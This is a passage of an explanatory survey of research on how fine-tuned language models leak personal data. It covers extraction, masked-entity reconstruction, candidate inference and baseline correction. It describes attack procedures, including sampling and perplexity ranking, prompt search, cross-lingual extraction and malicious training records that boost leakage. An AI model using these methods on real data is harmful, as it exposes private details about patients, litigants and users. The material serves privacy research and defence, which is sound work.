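# Which personal information leaks from fine-tuned language models: recovering people, places, organisations and products

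## Personal information in fine-tuned models and how leaks are measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words that might come next in a text or fill a gap in it. Organisations such as hospitals and law firms usually take an existing model, called the base model, which has learned general language from a very large body of text. They then train it further on a smaller body of their own text, such as patient notes, case files, e-mails or customer chats. This further training is called fine-tuning. It makes the model better at the organisation's own work, but it can also leave traces of the private text in the model, including people's names, addresses and medical histories.

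Researchers say a model has memorised particular training text when it retains more of that text than could be predicted from general knowledge of language. A model that continues "the capital of France is" with "Paris" reveals nothing private. Suppose instead that a model continues "the claimant, Ottoline" with "Pashcroft", and that Ottoline Pashcroft (an invented person, like everyone in the examples here) appears only in one law firm's files. The model most likely learned her name from those files.

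### How a model takes in private text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a next-word model, such as those of the GPT family, the probability of each token depends only on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

Pr(w₁, …, wₙ) = Pr(w₁) × Pr(w₂ | w₁) × … × Pr(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training raises the probability a model assigns to sentences in the training text. A common measure of this probability is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low for probable sentences. A sentence from the training text often has a lower perplexity than the same sentence with a different name, and many attacks exploit that difference.

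Fill-in models such as BERT are trained to restore hidden tokens from the words on both sides. This is very close to restoring a hidden name, and Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* that anyone who can query such a model can ask for the likeliest word in the gap. A next-word model can't directly use the text after a gap, so an attacker has to try different names and compare the resulting sentences. Lukas and colleagues still think next-word models may be the greater threat, because they are typically used in services that generate text, while fill-in models are often used in classifiers that reveal much less.

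It also matters what the developer trains the model to do. Lukas and colleagues fine-tune on whole records, so every name in them is something the model learns to predict. Chatbots usually go through supervised fine-tuning, which Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, describe as training on pairs of an instruction i and a response r. The training minimises

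L(θ) = −log f_θ(r | c, i)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and c for the context, such as earlier turns of the conversation. Only the response counts towards the loss. If a user types in a birth date, it affects the model indirectly; if the assistant repeats the date in a letter it drafts, the date becomes a direct training target. At the far end are Diera, Lell and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models*, who fine-tune BERT to sort e-mails and blog posts into categories, a task that never requires the model to reproduce a name at all.

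### Entities, identifiers and masking

A named entity is a word or phrase that names a particular thing, such as a person, organisation, place or product. Most researchers also include dates, sums of money and other numbers. The class an entity belongs to is its entity type, and software that finds entities and labels their types is an entity tagger. This task is called named entity recognition.

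Studies divide personal information into different types, so a success rate for "locations" in one paper may not cover the same things as in another. Lukas and colleagues use 21 classes and split places into three: countries and cities, other locations such as a numbered district, and facilities such as an airport. Diera and colleagues make the same split. *R.R* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses one location type that includes cities and countries.

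Entities also differ in how much they reveal about who someone is. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) defines a direct identifier as a value unique to one person, such as a full name, an e-mail address or a social security number. An indirect identifier, or quasi-identifier, does not single anyone out alone but may do so in combination with others. Examples are city of residence, birth date, nationality and employer. Gender, birth date and postal code together single out between 63% and 87% of the US population, according to research that the paper cites. Indirect identifiers are also far more common in running text. In TAB's court cases, 63% of the tokens that human annotators labelled belong to indirect identifiers and 4.4% to direct ones, according to *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023). A leaked city can therefore help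 identify someone, especially if a date leaks with it.

Masking means replacing an entity with a placeholder; many papers call it scrubbing or redaction. In a typical procedure, Lukas and colleagues run entity taggers over each sentence and replace everything the taggers find with the same neutral placeholder. Weaker versions keep more information. A placeholder may show the entity type, or the software may give every occurrence of one name the same code, so that a reader can still follow one person through a document. This makes the text more useful but also gives an attacker more information.

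Taggers look for fixed types of entity, so none of them finds all personal information. Pilán and colleagues note that a description of someone's appearance or political opinions can help to identify them without containing any named entity. They therefore call removing fixed types "de-identification" and reserve "anonymisation" for removing everything that could lead back to the person.

The main alternative to masking works on the training procedure. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that any one record has a provably limited effect on the model. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, a training procedure M and any set O of possible results,

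Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure and a smaller ε means a stronger limit. Lukas and colleagues train with ε = 8. Since e⁸ is about 3,000, the formal guarantee at that setting is loose, and whether the noise helps in practice is something researchers have to measure.

### Three tasks on one sentence

Lukas and colleagues divide attacks on entities by what the attacker knows. Suppose that a law firm has fine-tuned a next-word model on files that contain this sentence:

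> On 4 March 2019 Ottoline Pashcroft of Harrowmere told the court that Tarnbeck Freight had dismissed her.

In **extraction**, the attacker has access to the model and has never seen the sentence, masked or otherwise. The aim is to get the model to produce as many entities from its training text as possible, and the attacker succeeds with this one if "Ottoline Pashcroft" ends up on the resulting list. The formal version of the task is a little more generous. There the attacker also knows how the developer trained the model, what kind of text went in and how many different entities that text contains, and has to return a list no longer than that number. If C is the set of entities in the training text and C̃ is the attacker's list, the scores are

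recall = E[ |C ∩ C̃| / |C| ]

precision = E[ |C ∩ C̃| / |C̃| ]

where the bars count the members of a set, ∩ picks out the entities in both sets and E is the average over repetitions. If the files contain 200 different names, and the attacker lists 50 of which 20 are real, recall is 20/200, or 10%, and precision is 20/50, or 40%. Recall measures how much of the private text is exposed. Precision measures how far the attacker can trust a name on the list.

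Extraction recovers a name without its context. An attacker who extracts the name Pashcroft learns that she is probably somewhere in the firm's files, but not that she lost her job. The name alone can still be harmful. Lukas and colleagues observe that when a model trained on notes about cancer patients leaks a name, the leak discloses that the person had cancer.

**Reconstruction** starts from the masked sentence:

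> On █████ █████ of █████ told the court that █████ had dismissed her.

The attacker has this text and access to the model, and tries to recover the entity behind one mask, say the second. The other masks stay in place, which removes some of the most helpful context. The score is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first guess is right. A correct guess connects Pashcroft to a dismissal and a court case.

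Papers differ in what they count as a correct guess. Lukas and colleagues accept only verbatim matches, so "O. Pashcroft" would fail if the training data gave the full first name. Meng and colleagues accept any guess that contains the true entity, ignoring capitalisation. They also report how often the true entity appears anywhere among the candidates their attack generates, since an attack can fail either by never generating it or by ranking it too low.

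**Candidate inference** (PII inference in the original paper) also gives the attacker a list of possible answers that includes the right one. For example, the attacker might have the names of everyone who worked at the freight company and only need to choose among them. The score is again top-1 accuracy, but the baseline now depends on the length of the list. A blind guess succeeds 1% of the time with 100 candidates and 0.2% with 500, the two lengths that Lukas and colleagues test. In their experiments the wrong candidates also come from the training text, so the attacker cannot succeed just by recognising which name the model has seen before, and has to work out which name belongs in the sentence.

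All three tasks assume the attacker can see the probability of every possible next token. Some services return only finished text, which Furukawa and Oprea treat as a separate, weaker form of access.

Studies of these leaks define "recall" in different ways. Furukawa and Oprea try to recover details of a known person, and they define Recall@N as the share of attempts in which the right answer is among the first N guesses. Recall@1 is therefore the same as top-1 accuracy. Recall@N is not comparable, for any N, with the recall of an extraction attack, whose denominator is every entity in the training text.

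### Related attacks

Reconstruction closely resembles attribute inference, in which an attacker uses the model and the known details of a training record or person to work out an unknown one. The attacker may start with a masked document, as above, or with just a name and try to find the birth date. Furukawa and Oprea study this second case and call it targeted reconstruction. Sutton, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Named Entity Inference Attacks on Clinical LLMs*, treat recovering patients' names from de-identified notes as another variant.

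In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and only wants to know whether it was in the training text. *EL-MIA* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2025) applies this to single entities. The attacker has a sentence and a name, and wants to know whether the name appeared in that position in a training record. Lukas and colleagues show that a working candidate inference attack also serves as a membership test for sentences that contain an entity. However, a membership test is useful for candidate inference only if it can distinguish two sentences that differ in a few tokens.

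Other attacks recover properties of a whole fine-tuning dataset rather than individual records. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) infer, for example, how common a disease is among the patients in the dataset.

Profiling an author from their own posts does not require a leak from training, so keeping the posts out of every training set would not prevent it. The attacker gives the posts to a model and asks it to infer personal details about the writer. The tests in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) have a model infer personal attributes from a text's content, context and style. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that the risk of identification grows as the system sees more of a user's activity.

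### The texts that researchers use

Real private files are, for obvious reasons, hard to publish research on. The same few collections therefore recur.

The first dataset consists of judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR), which describe applicants, witnesses and events in detail. The full collection has about 11,500 cases. Lukas and colleagues split it into 118,161 records, each containing one numbered fact and averaging 88 tokens. Their tagger finds 16,133 different personal names, many of them full names, but only about a quarter of the records contain a name. Meng and colleagues fine-tune on 4,000 cases and attack 2,000. Both groups rely on software to decide what counts as an entity. The human annotations of Pilán and colleagues would be a better standard, but they cover only 1,268 cases, which Lukas and colleagues found too few for fine-tuning with differential privacy.

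The Enron e-mails are the correspondence of 158 employees of the Enron Corporation, which a US regulator released after an investigation. Estimates of the collection's size range from about 500,000 to 619,446 messages. The messages are informal and typically open with a greeting and end with the sender's contact details. In the sample that Lukas and colleagues use, 81% of records contain a personal name, often just a first name, and each name occurs nearly twelve times on average, compared with fewer than five in the ECHR records. Studies use very different subsets of the e-mails, so two results on Enron may not describe the same text. Diera and colleagues, for example, use 7,501 e-mails from seven folders.

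The standard collection for medicine is the 2014 i2b2 corpus, which contains 1,304 clinical records of 296 patients from the Partners Healthcare repository (*A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*). Its makers built it to test de-identification software, and its labels separate the names of patients, doctors and system users (*Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*). Researchers can obtain the notes under a data use agreement (*An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*). The released notes are anonymised, with realistic substitutes in place of the original names. Recovering a substitute name from a model therefore doesn't reveal the original, but it can still be used to measure leakage.

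### What the base model already knows

A model can guess an entity correctly without having learned it from the private text. Every model has a prior, the probability it gives an entity before any evidence from the private text, and for a large city or a famous person this can be high enough to produce the right answer. The surrounding text can also reveal the answer. In "Hello █████, I like your homepage ottolinepashcroft.example", almost any model will find the name. Entities that the base model already produces or guesses correctly are called baseline leakage.

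For extraction, Lukas and colleagues discard every entity that also appears in about 13 million tokens sampled from the base model. They sample about 4 million tokens from the fine-tuned model. For reconstruction and candidate inference, they discard every case that the base model gets right. They argue that whatever remains must come from the private text.

The rule undercounts leaks, as they acknowledge. For example, a hospital's model might reveal the diagnosis of a well-known actor whose name any base model can produce. The rule would exclude this leak because the actor's name is public, even though his diagnosis is not. It would also exclude a leak about a plumber with the same name. The undercount must be largest where the base model predicts best, since a fine-tuned model may have memorised a city that it could have predicted anyway.

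Other researchers account differently for what the base model already knows. Diera and colleagues remove every entity that also occurs in BERT's original training text (Wikipedia and a collection of books), then run the same attack on a BERT without fine-tuning. For Enron, this filter keeps 72% of personal names (7,717 of 10,712) but only 48% of countries and cities (739 of 1,551). Furukawa and Oprea subtract the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's when they compare models or levels of attacker knowledge. They also drop New York City and Los Angeles from their test because the base model predicts them for nearly every prompt. Meng and colleagues use the base model to help rank their guesses, but do not describe subtracting anything from the final score.

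These choices change the reported result. Suppose there are 100 masks, and the base model restores 12 of them while the fine-tuned model restores 30, including 10 of those 12. The fine-tuned model's plain accuracy is 30%. Subtracting the base model's accuracy gives 18 percentage points. Excluding the 12 masks that the base model restores leaves 20 correct answers out of 88, or 23%. All three figures describe the same model, so a reader comparing papers has to know which one each paper reports.

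The ECHR judgments and the Enron e-mails are public, so a base model may have seen them during its original training. Furukawa and Oprea argue that fine-tuning on such text may only make it easier to extract what the model had already learned. A name that the base model had learned but did not produce could therefore pass the exclusion test, even if fine-tuning contributed little to the leak. To avoid this, they insert synthetic personal details into medical and legal conversations, so that the base model cannot have seen those links between person and detail. This makes the measurement cleaner but somewhat less realistic.

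### Three situations that "masking" covers

Papers use the word masking, or scrubbing, for situations with very different risks.

In one setting, the model was trained on the original text and the attacker has a masked copy. For example, a court might publish redacted judgments while a contractor fine-tunes a model on the full ones. Meng and colleagues use this setting, as does the basic form of the reconstruction task. Masking here protects the published document but does not change the model. When Meng and colleagues conclude that "scrubbed training data is not safe", they mean that publishing the masked copy is unsafe if an attacker can access a model trained on the original.

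In another case, the developer masks the text and the model learns only from the masked version. Pashcroft's name is then absent from the fine-tuning text, so a correct guess can come only from the context or from what the base model knew. Lukas and colleagues tested a model trained on masked ECHR records. Reconstruction accuracy rounds to 0%, and candidate inference among 100 names reaches 1%, the same as blind guessing. Satvaty and colleagues nevertheless cite that paper as showing that attackers can still reconstruct entities when a model has trained on masked text. The literature sometimes confuses this case with the previous one in this way.

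In the remaining case, the tagger misses an entity, so it stays in text the developer believes is masked, and the model learns from it as from any other word. All taggers make such errors, and they are hard to see in the results because Lukas and colleagues use the same tagger to mask the training text and to count the leaks. If the tagger fails to recognise "Pashcroft" as a name, the name stays in the training text, and the tagger may miss it again in the model's output. They therefore describe their figures as a lower bound. The 0% for the masked model is good evidence about the names the tagger found, but much weaker evidence about those it missed.

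## Sampling a model to see which entities it produces

Untargeted extraction, in which the attacker has no particular person in mind, works because a language model can generate text from an empty prompt. A model fine-tuned on a law firm's files, for example, writes sentences that resemble those files, and some of the names in its sentences are real.

### From generated text to a list of names

Lukas and colleagues generate about 15,000 texts of 256 tokens each with the fine-tuned model, or roughly 4 million tokens in total. They sample each token from the 40 most likely candidates (top-k sampling with k = 40), so the texts vary but stay readable. An entity tagger then extracts every distinct entity of the type under study from the output. The researchers remove the entities that the base model also produces and compare the rest with those tagged in the training set.

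A real attacker cannot make that final comparison, but it is essential for measuring leakage because models often invent plausible details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that when a sentence calls for an e-mail address, a model will almost always write something that looks like one, whether or not the address exists. The paper therefore counts only the addresses it can verify in the training data.

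The same paper shows why researchers must first subtract the base model's output. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), had the Enron e-mails in its original training text. Without any fine-tuning, it produced 374 different addresses from those e-mails across 5,000 replies to a prompt that contained no personal information. Anyone who fine-tuned GPT-J on Enron and skipped the subtraction would count these addresses as leaks from fine-tuning.

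In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a small set of real pathology records leaked less personal information overall than its base model but more names, so comparing only the totals would miss the increase in names. According to the paper, the total fell because the dataset was too small to repeat most details often enough for the model to learn them, and because fine-tuning suppressed tendencies of the base model such as writing postcodes.

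### Extractability

Some names surface much more easily than others. Lukas and colleagues define the extractability of an entity C, for a model with parameters θ, as

Extractability(C; θ) = Σ_S Pr(S; θ) × Pr(C | S; θ)

where S runs over every sequence of tokens that could come before C. Each term is the probability that the model writes S and then continues with C. A name scores high if it fits contexts that the model often writes of its own accord. If the model would give the name only after one peculiar sentence, the score is low, because the model hardly ever writes that sentence without help. The model may have memorised such a name perfectly well, but an attacker who doesn't know the sentence is unlikely to find it.

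Nobody can compute the sum because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Generating many texts and recording the share that contain C gives an estimate, but a poor one for rare names. If "Ottoline Pashcroft" appears in one text in 100,000 on average, a sample of 15,000 texts will most likely not contain the name. Its score will then be zero, the same as for a name that never appeared in the model's training data.

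The cheaper estimate uses every name in the sample, including the wrong ones. It assumes that names occur only where grammar allows them and that entities of one type can stand in for each other. Suppose that the model generates "The applicant, Edmund Vask, appealed". The tagger marks "Edmund Vask" as a person. The researcher keeps the words before the name and reads off the probability that the model would have continued with "Ottoline Pashcroft" instead, which is the product of the probabilities of her name's tokens. The researcher repeats this at every other personal name in the sample and takes the average:

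estimate(C) = (1/m) × Σ Pr(C | S₀; θ)

Here m is the number of names the tagger found and S₀ is the text before each name. If the sample contains two names, and the model gives Pashcroft probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002 in their places, the estimate for Pashcroft is the average, 0.0004. The same sample can be used for any number of target names.

In the tests by Lukas and colleagues, the estimate rises and falls with the number of times a name appears in generated text. Some names appeared even though the estimate had rated them practically impossible to extract. Because it is an average per name, not per text, it is better suited to ranking names by risk than to predicting counts. It requires the name in advance, so it suits a developer checking a model before release or an attacker who already suspects that a certain person is in the data.

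### What GPT-2 leaked

Most later work refers to the 2023 results of Lukas and colleagues on GPT-2, a family of models that was already old by then. They fine-tuned four sizes of it on the ECHR judgments, the Enron e-mails and a set of Yelp reviews of doctors, dentists and other healthcare providers. For the three smaller sizes, the table shows recall followed by precision for personal names, the paper's main test case.

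| Training text | GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) | GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | GPT-2 Large (774 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR judgments | 9.4% / 24.9% | 13.0% / 28.1% | 23.0% / 29.6% |
| Enron e-mails | 6.3% / 33.9% | 6.6% / 27.1% | 7.2% / 35.4% |
| Yelp health reviews | 11.3% / 13.9% | 11.2% / 14.9% | 13.6% / 14.3% |

Recall of 23% on ECHR corresponds to about 3,700 of the 16,133 names. At a precision of 30%, the attacker's list would hold around 12,500 names, about 70% of which are not in the training data. Lukas and colleagues conclude that an attacker can be confident that a generated name comes from the training data, which seems too strong for the list as a whole but is closer to the truth for the names the model produces most often.

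Recall was lower on Enron, at 7%, than on ECHR, but the Enron text contains 105,880 different names, so more than 7,000 leaked, about twice as many as from the judgments. The gap in recall is probably partly due to the sample size. Four million tokens is more than a third of the length of the ECHR training text but less than a tenth of the length of the Enron text, so the Enron model had far less opportunity to produce the names it had learned.

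A larger sample raises recall but lowers precision. On ECHR, precision fell from 50% after 500,000 tokens to 30% after 4 million. The names a model is most likely to generate are mostly real. They appear early and then repeat, but each name counts only once. Invented names rarely repeat, so nearly every one makes the list longer. For example, a first batch of text might contain 50 real names and 50 invented ones. If a second batch has the same mixture, but 40 of its real names and none of its invented ones are already on the list, the list grows to 60 real names out of 160, and precision drops from 50% to 38%. An attacker who wants a short, reliable list should therefore stop early or keep only the names that recur.

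Lukas and colleagues also find that the text around a leaked name is mostly new. Sentences generated from an empty prompt scored close to zero on their measure of memorisation. For example, if the model writes that Pashcroft sued a bakery, it may have leaked a real name but made up the bakery.

### Repetition and model size

The strongest predictor of whether a name leaks is how often it occurs in the training text. Lukas and colleagues observe a linear relationship on all three datasets, with the model generating a name about twice as often if it occurs twice as often in the training text. Kandpal and colleagues had earlier found a steeper effect, in which leakage rises faster than repetition. They studied arbitrary passages and models trained from scratch, and Lukas and colleagues do not reconcile the two findings.

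Because the effect is linear, there is no number of repetitions below which a name is safe. At least 90% of the names in the ECHR records occur fewer than three times, and the undefended models (those trained without differential privacy or masking) leaked some names that occur only once. A name also has to appear only once in a model's output for the attacker to obtain it. Frequent names therefore leak in a short sample, while finding rare ones depends mostly on how much text the attacker is willing to generate and search.

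Larger models leaked more, but how much more depended heavily on the data. On ECHR, recall more than doubled between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large. On Enron it rose by one percentage point, and on the Yelp reviews by about two. The usual claim that bigger models memorise more held in these tests, but it is little help in predicting how much model size will matter for a particular set of private documents.

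Different models also leaked mostly different names, though a few of the most repeated ones came out of almost every model. A developer who tests one model can therefore estimate roughly how much another might leak, but learns much less about whose names it would leak.

### Longer samples and newer models

In *Private Investigator*, Keum, Shin and colleagues (2025) repeated the empty-prompt attack on a larger scale. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small and three newer models: GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), Apple's OpenELM (about 270 million) and Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7 billion). The training texts were the Enron e-mails and messages from the mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards. They generated 200,000 texts from each model, or about 51 million tokens, about thirteen times as many as Lukas and colleagues did.

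The Enron data in this study contain 163,420 different personal names. With an empty prompt, GPT-2 produced 19,746 of them (12%), GPT-Neo 13%, and OpenELM and Phi-2 about 20% each. Phi-2 is ten times the size of OpenELM, but it made only one pass over the data during fine-tuning while the other models made four, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 6% recall that Lukas and colleagues report for GPT-2 Small on Enron, because the subsets of e-mails differ and Keum and colleagues do not describe removing entities that the base models already produce. This matters for GPT-Neo because its original training text, a public collection known as the Pile, includes the Enron e-mails. The main results also count correct entities without giving the number of false ones, so they do not measure precision. Still, a much longer sample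 produces more names, so the recall figures from 2023 should not be treated as an upper limit.

Keum and colleagues mainly tested whether an attacker can do better than an empty prompt. They used a separate model of their own to search for short prompts that draw out personal details, and these prompts beat all four older methods they tried in 17 of 24 comparisons. For GPT-Neo on Enron, the number of names rose from 20,770 to 24,590, and the number of e-mail addresses nearly doubled. The methods also found partly different names. On the same model, the new prompts, the empty prompt and an older sampling method together found about 32,500 names, a third more than the best of them found alone. A developer who tests a model with only one method will therefore miss many of the names it can leak.

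When Keum and colleagues extended the sample for GPT-Neo to a million texts, new e-mail addresses appeared much more slowly, and the total levelled off at around 4,000 of the 75,307 in the training data. All three methods therefore missed most of the addresses, at least with this model. Repetition mattered here too. Of the addresses and phone numbers that only one method found, most occurred 6 to 10 times in the Enron data and 11 to 50 times in the mailing lists, but a few occurred only once.

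*Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) runs sampling attacks of this kind on a larger model, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same two collections of e-mails.

A model may still hold personal information that sampling fails to produce. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) studies models that fill gaps using the words on both sides. Given e-mails with only the personal details removed, an 8-billion-parameter model restored 1.4% of e-mail addresses exactly before fine-tuning on Enron and 40.5% afterwards. This attack gives the attacker far more information than untargeted extraction does, and the paper treats the figure as an upper bound.

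### Extraction in another language

The attacks so far use the language of the training text. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether that is necessary. Unlike in the work on GPT-2, the models were not fine-tuned on private text, and the attacker already has the 200 tokens that come before the personal detail. The passages come from English web pages in the Pile, and each leads up to one of 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 e-mail addresses or 3,000 phone numbers. The researchers used another model to translate the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German, then checked whether seven models would complete the translations with the right detail.

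Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters produced 548 of the handles from the English passages and 501, or 91% as many, from the Italian ones. For e-mail addresses the highest figure was 69% (Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, in Spanish), and for phone numbers it was 29%. Three older models trained mainly on English, GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-Neo, kept at most 45% of the handles, 17% of the addresses and about 4% of the phone numbers.

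Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual training makes this kind of leak easier. The percentages support that conclusion but make the English-centred models look safer than they are. GPT-J produced 444 handles from the Spanish passages and Qwen2.5 7B produced 440. GPT-J's percentage is lower mainly because it leaked more handles in English, 1,020 against Qwen's 591. The multilingual models did leak more e-mail addresses and phone numbers in absolute terms.

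Wording mattered more than language. When the researchers paraphrased the English passages, the models produced only a quarter to a third as many handles and addresses as before. For the multilingual models, this was fewer than after a faithful translation. When the researchers paraphrased the passages in another language, the number fell to about a tenth of the original. The translations were almost certainly new to the models, since a web search for 200 samples of each type found no copies.

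One weakness is that a model can sometimes predict the answer without having memorised it. A passage that mentions Ottoline Pashcroft several times makes a handle like "@opashcroft" fairly easy to predict. Nazare and colleagues do not test a model that was certainly not trained on the passages, and for the Llama and Qwen models they infer from the attack's success that the passages were in the training data. Guessing would also produce the order of the results, with handles first and phone numbers last. It is a less plausible explanation for the 111 phone numbers that Llama 3.2 3B completed from French text, so some of the transfer is very likely memorisation.

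A developer who tests a multilingual model only in the language of its training text will therefore see only part of the leak. The study also supports the finding that larger models leak more, since in English the larger model in each family leaked more of all three types.

### When strangers contribute to the training text

Companies often fine-tune on conversations that members of the public have submitted, so an attacker may be able to add to the training text as well as query the finished model. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea measured how much this helps. They fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 maths and coding records. The records contain no personal data, and the models leak whole questions written by other contributors. The attacker knows only the general subject and sees only finished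 text, whereas Lukas and colleagues also let the attacker see probabilities. A question counts as extracted when the model reproduces it almost word for word.

The base models reproduced between 0% and 0.5% of the questions, which rose to between 1.2% and 2.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. With 50 malicious records in the training data, about 1% of the total, the highest rate was 8.8%, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on maths, 3.7 times its rate without them. The effect was uneven, and the rate fell slightly for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the mixed maths and coding data. The best filter Furukawa and Oprea tried missed about 60% of the malicious records.

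As with GPT-2, sending more queries increased extraction. For the smaller Qwen2.5 on maths, with 100 malicious records, ten times as many queries raised the extraction rate from 6.5% to 19.3%. In ordinary fine-tuning, doubling the dataset from 5,000 to 10,000 records cut the rate by half or more in the two setups tested. With 100 malicious records, the same doubling left the rate almost unchanged.

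In the main tests, the training loss covered both the users' questions and the responses. When it covered only the responses, fewer questions leaked near-verbatim in every setup.

The GPT-2 experiments treat leakage as depending on the model, the data and the length of the sample. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiments, it also depends on who else supplied the data, and an attacker with only a chat window can exploit it. Their rates cannot be compared with the 23% recall for names in the ECHR judgments, because the maths questions average 64 tokens and the names only four. They did not test whether malicious records would also make a model leak more names from a hospital's notes or a law firm's files.

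## Restoring masked entities from the surrounding text

Sampling from an empty prompt gives an attacker names without their context. An attacker who holds a masked copy of the training text has the context and lacks only the names. Suppose that the law firm fine-tunes a model on its full files and publishes a copy of the Pashcroft file without the claimant's name and city:

> On 4 March 2019 █████ of █████ told the court that Tarnbeck Freight had dismissed her.

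The attacker wants to recover "Ottoline Pashcroft" or "Harrowmere".

### The most probable sentence

Lukas and colleagues treat reconstruction as a search. If S₀ is the text before the mask and S₁ the text after it, the attacker looks for the entity C that makes the whole sentence most probable:

Ĉ = arg max over C of Pr(S₀ C S₁; θ)

This probability is a product of three factors:

Pr(S₀ C S₁) = Pr(S₀) × Pr(C | S₀) × Pr(S₁ | S₀ C)

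Pr(S₀) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. Pr(C | S₀) measures how likely the candidate is after the words before the mask, and Pr(S₁ | S₀ C) measures how likely the rest of the sentence is after the candidate. In the example, most of the useful information comes after the mask. Many names could follow a date, but a model that has memorised this sentence will give "Tarnbeck Freight" a much higher probability after Pashcroft's name than after anyone else's.

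An exact search would have to score every possible string of tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of four tokens, and the attacker doesn't know how many tokens the name has. Fill-in models such as BERT don't avoid this problem, because they also require the length of the gap. Practical attacks therefore score only a few candidates, and they differ mainly in where those candidates come from.

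### Continuing from the words before the mask

The simplest method is to give the model the words before the mask, S₀, and accept the continuation C with the highest probability, Pr(C | S₀). This ignores everything after the mask. *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (2021) calls this the tab attack, because it resembles pressing the Tab key to accept a keyboard's suggestion. The name is unrelated to the TAB benchmark of court cases.

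To recover the name in the example, the attacker enters "On 4 March 2019", but the model may well continue with "the applicant". Even if it produces a name, nothing connects that name to Tarnbeck Freight.

The city is even harder to recover because another mask comes before it. Meng and colleagues point out that the attacker has to start the prompt after the earlier mask, or the model may generate more masks. That leaves only the word "of" as the prompt.

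### Sampling candidates and ranking them

Lukas and colleagues add the text after the mask in a second step. To recover the name, their attack proceeds as follows:

1. A public fill-in model replaces any other masks with its best guess. It might put "London" in place of the city.
2. The fine-tuned model continues "On 4 March 2019" many times, with some randomness. An entity tagger collects the personal names from these continuations.
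3. The attacker puts each name into the sentence and computes the perplexity of the whole sentence under the fine-tuned model. The name with the lowest perplexity is the answer.

Suppose the tagger finds "Edmund Vask" and "Ottoline Pashcroft" in the model's continuations. The model may have produced Vask more often, but the words "Tarnbeck Freight had dismissed her" are less probable after his name than after hers, so the attack chooses Pashcroft. If none of the continuations contains her name, the attack fails however good the ranking is.

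The fill-in model has to predict the person's name before it can recover the city. If it wrongly predicts "Smith", the attack then searches for Smith's city without the real name, which is the best clue to Harrowmere.

Ranking candidates by perplexity only approximates ranking them by sentence probability. Perplexity is an average per token, so the two rankings are certain to agree only when the candidates have the same number of tokens.

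The table gives top-1 accuracy for personal names, with continuation first and ranking second. The ranking attack used 64 candidates, and the figures exclude names that the base model already guessed correctly.

| Training text | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR judgments | 0.8% / 2.3% | 1.2% / 3.4% | 5.8% / 18.3% | 4.3% / 13.1% |
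| Enron e-mails | 0.6% / 6.3% | 0.7% / 7.3% | 1.8% / 12.7% | 2.2% / 15.3% |
| Yelp health reviews | 0.3% / 0.4% | 0.4% / 1.3% | 0.7% / 1.7% | 2.0% / 6.4% |

Ranking beat continuation in all twelve comparisons, usually by a factor of at least two and a half. The gain was largest on Enron, at nearly elevenfold for GPT-2 Medium. E-mails tend to name the recipient at the start, so continuation has almost no preceding text to use, while ranking can use the whole message.

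Lukas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable on all three datasets. That is broadly right, but on ECHR the largest model leaked less than GPT-2 Large under both attacks.

### Recollect and Rank

Attackers can also find candidates by using newer models' ability to follow instructions. In Recollect and Rank (R.R.), Meng and colleagues give the model the entire masked passage and ask it to write the passage out again with the gaps filled, so the prompt already contains the words on both sides of each mask. In the example, one reply might fill the gaps with Ottoline Pashcroft and Harrowmere, and another with Jane Marlow and Leeds. Each reply supplies one candidate for the name and one for the city.

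The researchers query the model 40 times for each entity, using settings that make the replies vary, and a tagger collects the entities of the right type from the replies. In the ECHR and Enron texts, each mask shows the entity type and a number, which gives the model more information than blacked-out text would.

R.R. then scores each candidate with both the fine-tuned model and the base model:

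score(C) = (L − (L_r + b)) / (L_r + b) = L / (L_r + b) − 1

L is the fine-tuned model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity. R.R. computes it only from the mask onwards, because the words before the mask are the same for every candidate. L_r is the base model's loss on the same words, and b is a positive constant. R.R. selects the candidate with the lowest score.

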